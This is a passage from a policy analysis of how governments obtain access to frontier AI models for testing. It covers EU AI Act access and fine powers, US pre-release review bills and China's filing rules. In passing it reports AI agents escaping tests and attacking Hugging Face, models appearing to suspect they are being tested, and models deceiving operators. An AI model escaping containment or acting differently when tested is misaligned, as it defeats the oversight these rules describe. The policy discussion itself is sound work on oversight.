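Canada's industry department, ISED, has published guidance for the institutes' network. *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state the purpose and method of a test, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. It gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

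Access that a developer refused could fit under limits on this list, but it should have its own entry. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether evaluators looked for a problem and didn't find it or had no means of looking. Evaluators reporting honestly on the 30-day review would name the version tested, state that a failure rate of up to three in 10,000 remains possible, report how often the model seemed to suspect a test, and list what the developer would not provide.

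Evaluators' candour about the scope of their tests and their doubts helps only if people can read it. ISED recommends sharing dangerous test questions and methods of defeating safeguards with trusted bodies and the developer, but withholding them from the public. That is reasonable, and it still lets evaluators publish the scope and the doubts. The secrecy around the American framework lets them publish much less.

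The guidance that the institutes have agreed on through the International Network deals mainly with automated tests of capability. It does not cover tests of behaviour and safeguards, and it expressly excludes the interpretation of results. These omissions are manageable for UK AISI, which does not decide on releases and can publish its doubts about a result. An authority that decides whether a model may be released has to approve or refuse it despite the same doubts.

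## The European Union's power to demand access

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to open a model to testers and fine it for refusing, though developers don't need approval before they release a model. No other Western jurisdiction has such a detailed access power over frontier models in force. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so it has been able to use this power for only four months.

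### From a letter to the model

The Commission's mildest formal power comes from *Article 91* of the AI Act, which lets it ask a provider (the Act's word for a developer) for the documents the Act requires it to keep, or for any other information needed to check the provider's compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information and the deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

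The European Commission's *Article 92* covers access to the model itself. The AI Office may evaluate a model when the answers to its letters are not enough to judge compliance. It may also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks at Union level", "in particular" after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office. The words "in particular" mean that the Office need not wait for an alert. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

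The Office therefore needs a reason each time it requests access, and has no general right to receive every new model. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that providers that have not signed the Code of Practice may receive more requests for information and access than those that have. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed.

Article 92 gives little detail about the access. It mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission must state its reasons and set a deadline when it requests access. Before the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

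Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet. It also gives a lower limit, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% limit to both. The EU's rules for online platforms allow fines of up to 6% of turnover, and its data protection law allows up to 4%.

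Besides imposing fines, the Commission can ask a provider under Article 93 to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* contradicts this, listing restriction, withdrawal and recall among the measures the Office may request. Scannell's other point, that a restricted model may still be available on the internet, is harder to answer.

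### What the Commission may ask for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details of access. To get access, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and sets a time limit. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how many requests it can handle in a given time). Throughput matters because a search for rare behaviour can take tens of thousands of runs, which a developer's ordinary query limits might not allow.

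The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. It may include an API, internal access, source code, the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. It may also include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. This goes further than the deepest of Charnock and colleagues' three levels, which does not list the weights. The Commission may ask for any of these, but it could decide that a particular question needs only an API. A demand for the weights just to measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests would be hard to justify.

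Providers must also make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. Such constraints could include query limits, filters that block dangerous prompts and automatic suspension of suspicious accounts. It is less certain that the Commission could demand a helpful-only version, meaning one without refusals. A company could argue that a version it never released is a different model, which the decision doesn't cover. The Commission could then ask for the weights of the released model and train the refusals out itself, if it had the staff and computing power.

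The regulation's list does not include interviews with staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview employees during investigations. But a law firm's article on the legal site Mondaq describes the power to interview people and inspect premises as part of the AI Office's supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own model. If that is right, investigators studying the model itself would have to ask their questions in writing or in a structured dialogue.

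The Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could record the activity of the Commission's testers, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the testers' prompts would learn which risks worried the Commission, and could train the model's next version to pass the same tests. But logs help to catch accidents, as Anthropic's search of its own test records showed. If the provider's logs are off, the Commission's testers need to keep equally good records themselves.

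The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, whether the Commission has appointed them before, and whether they have had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. An automatic bar on recent contracts would have shut out METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire because of their agreements with OpenAI. Experts must declare their interests and protect confidential information, and the Commission must assess their security procedures before appointing them.

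The Commission can recruit experts through an open call or a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. An open call may produce a standing list of experts for later evaluations. A provider may object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also remove an expert if a material change casts serious doubt on their independence or if they fail to keep secrets safe.

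In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, which may include keeping a model off the market. It must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and that an infringement is apparent at first sight. This is the closest the EU comes to requiring approval before release, but the Commission must already have evidence against the model.

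### One request, from first letter to fine

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion sells a frontier model in the EU, and outside researchers report that the model can help break into hospital networks. The AI Office first raises the matter informally. The company replies that its own tests found no such ability, so the Commission sends an Article 91 request for the full test reports and gives the company three weeks to answer. The Act doesn't set this deadline, and the company may ask for an extension if it gives reasons.

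The company's lawyers send a summary that leaves out how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. The AI Office considers this insufficient and consults the AI Board, and the Commission adopts an access decision requesting the model with its filters off, its unedited reasoning and enough throughput for 30,000 runs. The Commission also requires the company to disable logging and appoints two experts. The company objects that one of them worked for a competitor eight months earlier, but the Commission has already considered that contract and keeps the expert. The regulation does not suspend the evaluation during this dispute.

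At the deadline, the company provides an ordinary customer account with the usual filters and query limits. The Commission concludes that these constraints materially impede the evaluation, opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents behind the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the unredacted file if they keep it confidential.

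If the company's reply does not persuade the Commission, the Commission can fine it up to €600 million. The company can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission can impose the fine up to five years after the refusal ends. Each new request for information or access restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

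After all this, the company could have paid €600 million and still not have opened the model. In explaining how to set the amount, Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would grow for as long as the company refused. But the sentence that gives the Commission its power refers only to fines, so the company could challenge a daily charge. The Commission could put more pressure on the company by threatening its sales. It could use the researchers' report as evidence of a serious risk, ask the company to restrict the model, and fine it again if it ignored the request. A company that earns a great deal in Europe would probably open the model long before then.

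### What the Commission has done so far

Since 2025 the AI Office has held informal technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Commission calls these its "first tool of choice", and the Office reserves its formal powers for cases they cannot resolve. The first formal requests for information went out in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while the Mondaq article gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better with *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), which reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent requests to more than 30 companies.

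Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in October that the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about twenty, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission also sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations because, Virkkunen said, the models had become so advanced that judging them took great expertise and enough time.

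In the safety letters, the Commission asked companies what access they gave to external evaluators and what they did with the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital, an AI compliance firm. It also asked about monitoring after release and protection against theft of the model, whether by people or by other AI systems. The Commission was using its power to request documents to check on the outside testing that the Code of Practice expects of its signatories.

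Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says that each letter was titled "Simple request for information", and this title creates some legal doubt. The Mondaq article explains that when the AI Office supervises AI systems, a company need not answer a "simple" request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Article 91, which covers the models themselves, doesn't distinguish simple requests from others, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. A company that ignored one of the August letters would therefore be relying on the letter's title despite the text of the Act.

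In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that the hacking incidents led the Commission to send both companies more specific questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission cannot get information by letter that a company doesn't have, which is one reason to want access to the systems as well.

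By 24 November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each replied to two requests for information from the Commission, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson did not confirm this, saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not used Article 92 against the two companies whose agents caused the most concern, and it has not announced an access decision against any other company.

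ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has nevertheless gained access to two frontier models. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September. It did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 until September, five months after the company announced Mythos and more than three months after it agreed in principle to give ENISA access. In the meantime, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to have access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice.

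The Commission did not use its power to demand access, which comes from Article 92 of the AI Act. The Next Web attributes that power to Article 55, which sets duties for providers. The Commission has not said whether the prospect of enforcement led Anthropic to provide access sooner. Virkkunen had publicly warned before August that access "will become mandatory" where necessary, according to Agence Europe. But GPT-6 Astra came out after the same deadline and reached ENISA in a week, which suggests that the difference in speed was mainly due to the companies. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received. An Article 92 decision would have required the Commission to specify the access in writing, though it might not have published the decision.

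The Commission would need people and equipment to use its power often. Agence Europe reports that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began, and Fortune reports that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. For testing, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser. It has also issued a call for tenders for technical assistance on AI safety, which includes evaluating the safety and security of agents, according to the European Commission. Testers could work on a provider's own infrastructure, since the regulation allows access to it, but they would then depend on the provider's containment.

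Hungary has proposed going beyond occasional requests by placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026). The implementing regulation could support long visits because it allows employee-level access and sets no maximum period, but each visit would still need a stated purpose and a time limit.

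Martino Lena doubts that access is enough. Developers decide what "safe" means, which result settles a question and when to stop testing, and the AI Office cannot see these choices by running the model. She proposes a public classification that would require developers to disclose these choices but not dictate them. Article 91 already allows the Commission to ask how a company made such a decision if it needs the answer to judge compliance, and her proposal would make the answers public.

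### Models that are not on the market

OpenAI had not released the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. Lawyers and officials disagree about whether the Commission could have demanded access to it.

On the narrow reading, the EU could not demand access to an unreleased model. The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that a company has not yet placed on the market or put into service. *Article 91* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the definition of a provider as a body that develops a model and places it on the market. Articles 91, 92 and 101 apply to providers, and a company arguably isn't yet the provider of a model it hasn't released, even if it sells others. The limit also makes sense because the EU's claim to regulate an American company rests largely on what the company sells in Europe, and a right to inspect experiments in California would stretch that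 claim considerably.

The broad reading relies on the other half of the exemption, which leaves testing in real-world conditions unprotected. An agent that breaks into a real company is hard to describe as a laboratory experiment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes.

Other parts of the Act also apply before release. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce the risks that arise from development. These duties would make little sense if the Act didn't cover unreleased models at all, but they are weaker evidence for a right of access, because the Act could require a company to report on a model in development without letting officials test it. The clause on employee-level access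 doesn't settle whether officials can access unreleased models either, since it describes how deeply testers may examine a model that Article 92 already covers.

The Commission has taken a position between the two readings. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model "might" count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

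| Situation | Narrow reading | Commission's stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Model on sale in the EU | Act applies | Act applies |
| Unreleased model escapes from a test and affects the EU market | Act does not apply | Act applies |
| Unreleased model in use inside the company | Act does not apply | Act might apply, case by case |
| Unreleased model in a contained test | Act does not apply | Act does not apply |

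Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption covers an escape, because the danger begins when the technology becomes available, before any formal launch. The Commission's position has a similar gap, because if the right to test an unreleased model begins when the model escapes, European testers can use it to help explain an accident but not to prevent one.

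The Commission can sometimes act without first establishing that a model was on the market. It can send a company letters about an incident involving an escaped model, as it did in the autumn, and it can ask to test the closest released model. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would shift the argument from the model's status to the company's conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic could contest that in court. A company that received an access decision for an unreleased model could also go to court, and the narrow reading would be its obvious defence.

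## Giving a government agency the model before release

The European Commission needs a reason before it can order a developer to give it access to a model, and its power to do so is clearest once the model is on the market. Several American bills would instead require developers to give a named agency every sufficiently dangerous model a set number of days before release, whether or not anyone suspected a problem. Congress has passed none of them, and the two from 2026 differ on whether the agency could delay the release.

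### Twenty-one days with the NSA

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) in the U.S. Senate in July 2026. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes, access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. The NSA would receive the model weights and the configuration files and software needed to run them. It could then run its own copy without the developer watching, train the model to stop refusing requests, and examine its internal workings.

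The bill does not require the developer to provide its own test results, details of the training or time with its engineers, so the NSA's staff would have to learn about an unfamiliar model without that help. They would also have only 21 calendar days, which contain 15 working days, five fewer than the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

The bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It sets no threshold for computing power or company size. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST, with members from government, industry and elsewhere, would work out which capabilities count. The Board would have to hold its first meeting within 120 days, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing that work. The words "could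 be modified" make sense for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. But if a model stays on the company's servers, the same words could make the bill cover it because of dangerous capabilities that few outsiders would be able to unlock.

After testing a model, the NSA would offer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". It points out that the bill does not specify what happens if the NSA hasn't finished after 21 days, how the two sides would settle a dispute over the results, or how a company would take part in a classified review. Without rules on the company's role in that review, the NSA might tell a developer that its model was dangerous but not explain why.

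The bill would also let others try the model before release. The NSA would run a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure and the companies that build their systems could see what the model does to those systems. Independent researchers could use the test-bed too, but the NSA could limit what they publish to protect secrets.

### Thirty days, or sixty

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. In June, Gottheimer had called Trump's voluntary testing order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

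The bill would have the Commerce Department write rules for the models it covers, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and release plans, which Warner's bill does not require. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

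The review would look for capabilities that enable serious cyber attacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It is much less suited to detecting whether a model deceives its operators or breaks out of a test, which is what went wrong in the summer of 2026. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has staff with clearances and knows a great deal about hacking. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may value some of the abilities it would be asked to restrain. It also publishes little.

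An earlier bill, S.2938, would have the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, evaluate advanced AI systems. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in 2025. The text on congress.wiki gives the department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers would have to supply details such as how they trained a system and how it is built, and nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties. This restriction is weaker than one based on the testers' recommendations, because it depends only on whether the developer has cooperated.

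### One model under both 2026 bills

Suppose a developer hands the same model to the NSA under each of the 2026 bills. On day 18 the testers find that the model can write working attacks on the software that runs water plants, and they want the developer to add a filter that will take two weeks to build. The table assumes that the 30-day period starts at the handover and that the NSA uses its full extension before making its recommendations.

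| Day | Warner's bill | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer hands over the weights and software | Developer gives access and describes its training, safety tests and release plans |
| 18 | NSA finds the problem and advises a filter | NSA finds the problem and keeps testing |
| 21 | Developer may launch without the filter | Developer must wait |
| 30 | Model may have been on sale for nine days | NSA takes its extension |
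| 60 | No further step | NSA recommends the filter |
| 74 | No further step | Developer finishes the filter and launches |

A careful developer would follow the advice under Warner's bill and launch on day 32, six weeks earlier than under the other bill. The other bill accepts that delay to make sure that a careless developer builds the filter too. The NSA could shorten the delay by sharing its findings as it made them, which would let the developer start on the filter on day 18 under either bill.

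If the NSA had made no recommendation by day 60, the developer could have launched without the filter. This default stops an understaffed agency from blocking a model simply by being slow. It also tempts an agency that is running out of time to issue sweeping recommendations at the deadline, because even a vague demand would block the launch.

Both timetables are hard to apply to a model that changes during the review. Warner's bill does not specify whether the 21 days start again if a developer improves its model on day 10. The American AI Security Act requires a new review after a substantial modification, so a developer might worry that retraining the model to satisfy the NSA would count as a substantial modification. The Commerce Department would have to settle that in its rules.

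### What a refusal would cost

Warner's bill would fine a developer that did not give the required access at least $100,000 for each day that its model is on the market without the NSA's guidance. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported, or about $185 million a day. Warner's minimum fine is about 0.05% of that daily revenue and would come to $36.5 million over a year. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum of $1 million a day is about 0.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue. The EU's maximum fine for refusing access, 3% of annual turnover, would be about $2 billion for a company with revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

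These figures are minimums, and Warner's bill names no maximum, so the Attorney General could ask for much more. Before acting, the Attorney General would have to notify the developer and allow seven days to comply. To comply, the developer would have to take the model off the market and give the NSA access. Doing so would hurt the developer far more than paying the minimum fine, but the bill does not give the government power to take the model off the market, so a developer that preferred to pay could keep selling it.

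A company could apparently also launch a model without telling anyone, sell it until NIST noticed, and avoid the fine by withdrawing it within the seven days. A developer that had published its model's weights could not comply, because it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

### China's assessment and filing rules

China already has a form of review before public release. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, explains that China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization", roughly those that could influence what large numbers of people think or do. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which manages registries of algorithms and models.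 On paper, the company carries out the assessment and the state receives the result, whereas under the American bills the agency would run the model itself.

China's assessment also has a different focus. Carvao describes the Chinese system as closely tied to information control and content restrictions. Under such a test, a chatbot that criticises the government is a bigger problem than one that finds flaws in software. Moonshot AI is a Chinese company with a public chatbot, yet its Kimi K3 attempted cyber exploits in the British and American tests. That is only one model, and Moonshot may control its Chinese service more tightly than the version the testers used.

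Carvao's account, an American commentary on the legal duties, gives no figures for how long a filing takes, how often officials run their own tests or how many services they have rejected. It therefore can't show whether officials use the system to block services or mainly to register them. China's AI industry has remained competitive under these rules, which is evidence against the idea that any compulsory step before release cripples developers. But a company that assesses its own chatbot for forbidden content risks much less delay than one waiting for an intelligence agency to finish a weapons test.

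### The argument over a release gate

Sexton's memo for Third Way argues for compulsory vetting by comparison with cars, medicines and nuclear energy, which the United States regulates before they reach the public. A model that failed its review would stay off the market. Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get each model first, and decisions to block a model to be temporary and reversible wherever possible. He also wants evaluations to be as transparent as practicable and the rules to be light enough that they don't drive out smaller competitors.

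The case for acting before release depends partly on whether anyone could act afterwards. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's servers, as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic showed, and this stops much of the possible harm, but it cannot recall published weights. Some harms are also too large for anyone to pay for, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that licensing and independent testing must therefore come first. Requiring review before release is thus easiest to justify for open-weight models and for the gravest risks, such as biological weapons.

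Anthropic had mostly pushed for transparency rules before June 2026, when its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party tests, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block* reports that he compared AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" and wanted the government to be able to block a model that presented unacceptable risks.

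On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists five proposals:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators with employee-like access
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor
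- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes him as saying "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A company with one family of models can spread the cost of a review over billions of dollars in sales, while a small firm that adapts models for individual business customers might face a review for each customer's model.

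The strength of this objection depends on which companies a law covers. The Decoder reports that the framework Anthropic published in June would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Almost no start-up would meet these thresholds. Warner's bill has no such thresholds, so a ten-person company that retrained a powerful open-weight model could have to give the NSA the model's weights 21 days before every launch. Sacks's argument about fixed costs is much stronger against that bill than against the proposal he was answering. But exempting small companies has a drawback, because a model they adapt can be as dangerous as the original.

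Sacks has also asked why the companies need a law at all. In a September post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Sam Altman to go ahead and slow down, since their companies were the frontier, and said that product liability already gave them reason to be careful. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), that by speaking up the companies also appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, shortly before expected stock market listings.

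Amodei answers that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but this does not bind Google or a Chinese competitor. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants liability to stay in place alongside regulation and states to remain free to set stricter rules. This makes the charge of regulatory capture less persuasive, because companies that hope to benefit from federal rules usually ask for protection from lawsuits and state laws in return. thezvi worries instead that compulsory tests and risk reports might be ineffective, and notes that Anthropic already writes one safety document for California's law and keeps another of its own.

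Requiring approval before release also gives officials a power they could misuse. Sacks predicts that a federal AI department would refuse to approve models until developers dealt with "disinformation and misinformation", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a hostile account of Democratic plans. The American AI Security Act would be poorly suited to this because its reviews cover weapons and cyber attacks. China's rules, which focus on public opinion, are closer to what Sacks describes. Carvao recommends that any American system include a narrow list of risks, fixed time limits and rights of appeal, each of which would make political misuse harder.

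### Delay, defenders and the comparison with drugs

In a podcast quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks calls government approval a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and says that regulators of drugs and aircraft take years to approve new products. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, would accept reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks", according to Carvao. Warner's 21 days would fall within that range, but 60 days probably would not.

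Delaying a release harms the people a review is meant to protect, among others, because defenders use new models to fix flaws before attackers get similar ones. If defenders had to wait 60 days for a closed model, they would lose about two of the four to seven months by which open-weight Chinese models trail closed ones in hacking, according to UK AISI's findings.

Defenders need not wait, though, if the restriction applies only to general release. Under Sexton's proposal they would get the model first, and Warner's test-bed would at least show infrastructure operators what to expect. Early access can leave defenders better off than an ordinary launch, when attackers get the model on the same day. The American AI Security Act would allow this only if the Commerce Department's rules let developers share a model with selected defenders during the NSA's review.

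Supporters of a pre-release check often compare AI models to drugs. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues that laboratories should be free to experiment with AI models, as they are with new compounds, and that the barrier should be between the laboratory and the public. The comparison is useful in one respect, since the public accepts that a company's own confidence in a product is not enough. Sexton accepts that it also raises the downside of caution, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

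The comparison is weaker in other ways. Drug trials measure what happens to patients like those who will take the drug, but evaluators of AI models have no equally good way to represent the people who will use a model, including those who will use it in attacks. A drug's chemical formula also stays the same after approval, while developers update their models every few months. And drugs face a barrier earlier than the Observer article suggests. In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration before it first tries a new drug on people, and it may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The nearest equivalent for AI is a review before the developer lets a model act on real systems, which may happen long before the model goes on sale.

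### Models that stay inside the company

The 21-day period in Warner's bill ends when a developer introduces a model "into interstate or foreign commerce", and the American AI Security Act applies before release or deployment. A model that the developer uses only in its own research would probably fall under neither bill. Even with both bills in force, OpenAI's prototype, the main model in the attack on Hugging Face, could have behaved as it did.

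The gap between companies' internal models and the ones they release may be growing. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, according to an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. The article also reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. A strict review before release could widen the gap, because a developer that expected to fail could keep the model in-house, where it might speed up the company's research and where no outsider would have a right to see it.

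Amodei's plan goes further than either bill, because the risk assessments would come before training or internal use. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. A wait gives outsiders time to test the model but no right to do so, so the law would also need to require developers to give them access.

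Such a duty is harder to write than one tied to a launch date, because developers start using some checkpoints informally and retrain them often. If each one needed a 21-day review, the agency would be overwhelmed by experimental models, most of which pose little danger. A law could use Anthropic's test and cover only models that advance the frontier, but someone would have to measure whether a model does so before the review began, and at first only the developer could.

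Another approach is to act once something has gone wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced after the Hugging Face attack, would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down or shut off their models. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Like an investigation after an incident, this power would depend on someone noticing the danger first.

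### What the new Congress could pass

Warner's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026). AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors for it. The American AI Security Act went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters will have to introduce them again.

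The next Congress will be friendlier to such a law. Democrats won the November elections and will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats could therefore easily reach a simple majority in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win those votes because several Republican senators, including Hawley, already want stronger rules.

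The president is the larger obstacle. Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", according to the Associated Press. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, 11 more than the Democrats have, and 290 in the House, 31 more than they have. Wiblin suggests adding provisions to bills that Congress must pass anyway. Members are already trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Warner's version would be easier to fit into such a bill than a release gate, because the executive order already gives the NSA a central role in testing, and a duty to hand over a model for 21 days is not the kind of licensing that the order disclaims.

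Before the election, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs its Commerce Committee, were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge its decisions in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Lau and colleagues report. Some Democrats who expect to lead committees are resisting a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them. Supporters of an access law may therefore have to persuade several committees with different ideas about who should do the testing.

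## A duty to hire an outside evaluator

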